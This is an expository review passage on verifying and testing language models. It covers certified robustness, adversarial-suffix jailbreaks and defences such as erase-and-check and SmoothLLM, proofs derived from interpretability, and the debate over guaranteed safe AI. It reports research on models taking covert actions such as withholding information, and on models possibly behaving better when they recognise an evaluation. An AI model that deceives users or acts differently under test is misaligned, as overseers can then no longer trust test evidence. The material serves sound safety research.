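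All these radii are distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a transformer first converts tokens. A slightly brighter photograph is still a photograph, but most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues calculate that their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token. By that calculation, the certified region contains no text except the original, so the certificate doesn't cover a reworded question.

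Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. Their example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when asked. People can ask in countless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?" Small regions around known questions are easy to verify but contain almost no other questions, and larger regions contain more but are harder to verify.

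Casadio and colleagues generate rephrasings of a question and draw a box around their embeddings. These boxes were easier to verify than simple balls and contained more unseen sentences. But someone has to check the rephrasings. When asked to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", a language model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". The new question is no longer about whether the chatbot is human, so a proof that the network treats both sentences the same way would guarantee a wrong answer to one of them.

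Listing the allowed changes removes the need for a distance measure. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable versions, there are about 95 trillion possible sentences, too many to test one by one. Ataei shows how to calculate the exact worst case over such a list, but again only for a single attention head.

### Testing without a coverage measure

Huang's group says that automated testing of an LLM needs a rule for judging answers, a coverage measure and a way to generate tests. Their rule compares the model's answer with a person's. This is much harder than comparing labels, because two good answers to a medical question may share few words, while "take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" differ by one word but give very different doses.

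Some researchers see three obstacles to measuring coverage in large language models. The models are too large for their internal states to be explored, texts have no natural order that a test generator could follow, and the same input can give different outputs. Size alone rules out some of the older measures. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons outside its attention components, so sign-sign coverage of neighbouring layers would involve about 104 million pairs. *LeCov* (2024) proposes measures for LLMs based on attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty. These still count internal conditions, so the earlier doubts about whether coverage tracks faults also apply to them.

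Developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions, and on red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make the model misbehave. Red-teaming is debug testing, so it can't give a failure rate. A benchmark gives a failure rate only for its own questions, which aren't sampled from real use. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that small datasets and inconsistent methods also make results hard to compare.

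Randomness increases the number of runs needed to test a model. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time, a tester has to run that prompt 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Test results can also go out of date without the user knowing. Huang's group cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that their behaviour had changed significantly.

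### Defences with a guarantee

The 2023 survey describes RanMASK, a version of randomised smoothing for text. It hides random words in many copies of a sentence, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If a sentence has 20 words, each copy shows four of them, and an attacker replaces two, about 63% of copies show neither replaced word, so the attack can change at most 37% of the votes. A label that wins 87% of the votes would therefore keep its majority. The drawback is that the classifier must run many times and gets only a fifth of the sentence each time.

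This protects a classifier with a fixed set of labels. An LLM that writes free text needs a different kind of guarantee, for example that it will refuse a harmful request even when an attacker adds tokens designed to stop it refusing. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides one with a method called erase-and-check. A separate filter checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, and rejects the prompt if it flags any version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens to the end, one of the first 21 versions is the original request, so any request the filter would catch alone is also caught with such an ending. In the paper's tests, this certified more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the filter still let through more than 90% of harmless ones.

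The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, it runs 21 times if the 20 tokens can only be at the end, 1,811 times if they can be a single block anywhere, and more than 10^20 times if they can be scattered. More runs also produce more false alarms, because one flagged version is enough to block the prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts.

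The guarantee also depends on the filter, so it doesn't cover a harmful request reworded to get past it. Nor does it cover an addition of 21 tokens. Some limit on length may be unavoidable, since Huang's group cites work suggesting that any behaviour with some chance of occurring can be triggered by a long enough prompt.

SmoothLLM, another 2023 defence, alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority. It needs far fewer runs, but its guarantee assumes that an attack fails once enough of its characters change. A tester can check this assumption for known attacks but not for future ones.

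### From explanations to proofs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a network do what. Researchers had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, numbered 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether this holds for nearby inputs. At a radius of 0.0005, they could certify that head 0.10 kept attending most to the same token in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for head 0.1 in only one. At 0.002 they could certify neither head in any sentence.

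In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower limit on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, and compared 102 ways of proving such a limit.

A network that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can run them all. This proves how the network behaves, but each extra number makes the proof 64 times longer. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. If the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, a computer can check numbers in groups of three, about 262,000 cases, and combine the results. The shorter proof may give a looser bound, because it has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

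*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher minimum, a shorter proof, or both. This avoids the flaw in the 2018 survey's definition of a valid explanation, because an explanation that ignored the network would usually give a useless bound, however convincing it sounded.

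The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight, and the proof has to assume that the errors from the unexplained parts add up in the worst possible way. Ten such errors of up to 0.1 each could total 1, although with random signs the total would typically be about 0.3. A model with many layers has far more of them. The transformers in the study had one layer and none of the ordinary neurons that make up much of an LLM, so nobody has shown that the approach works on a model people use.

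### When a model can recognise a test

Every failure rate in a safety case depends on the system behaving in use as it did under test. Unlike a thermostat, a language model may pick up on signs that a prompt comes from an evaluation and respond differently. The poisoned two-neuron network in the previous section shows how test evidence can then mislead. It passes every test with x2 at or below 0.9, so those tests don't reveal the poisoning.

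In September 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models' written reasoning also contained more references to being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

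A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reached its output, so the model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. An assessor can compare test results with records from real use, and should give less weight to a low failure rate if the tests were easy to recognise.

### The dispute over proof for advanced AI

A proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every input in its region whether or not the input looks like a test. This is part of the appeal of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who led the work that introduced adversarial examples. They propose three components:

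- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

This moves the requirement from the network's outputs to their consequences, as did the 2018 survey's suggestion of starting from the whole machine. The difficulty then lies in the world model. Even a correct proof about Uber's car would not have helped Elaine Herzberg if it assumed that people cross only at crosswalks.

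In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols, so they can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. At best, one can prove things about rough approximations over short periods. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve systems too complex to model and starting conditions that nobody can measure. He adds that checking a proof about a machine also requires inspecting the machine, and he doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

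Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders of the approach point out that it offers guarantees relative to a model rather than certainty, and that the model can include uncertainty. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using approximate models with safety margins. A world model needs to cover only what matters for one use, which is far easier for a machine in a fenced-off factory cell than for a chatbot that anyone can use.

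The two sides agree more about narrow systems than their titles suggest. The ACAS Xu networks have a few inputs with physical meaning, and the movement of aircraft is well understood, so a useful world model is realistic. A general-purpose assistant would need a specification of which effects of a conversation on a person are acceptable and a world model that predicts those effects, and nobody has written either.

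Some of Dickson's pessimism about help from AI now looks too strong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs. As with the checked proofs described earlier, nobody has to trust the program that writes such a proof, so the verifier's part of the scheme becomes easier. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the world model is accurate. Establishing that still takes measurements of the world.
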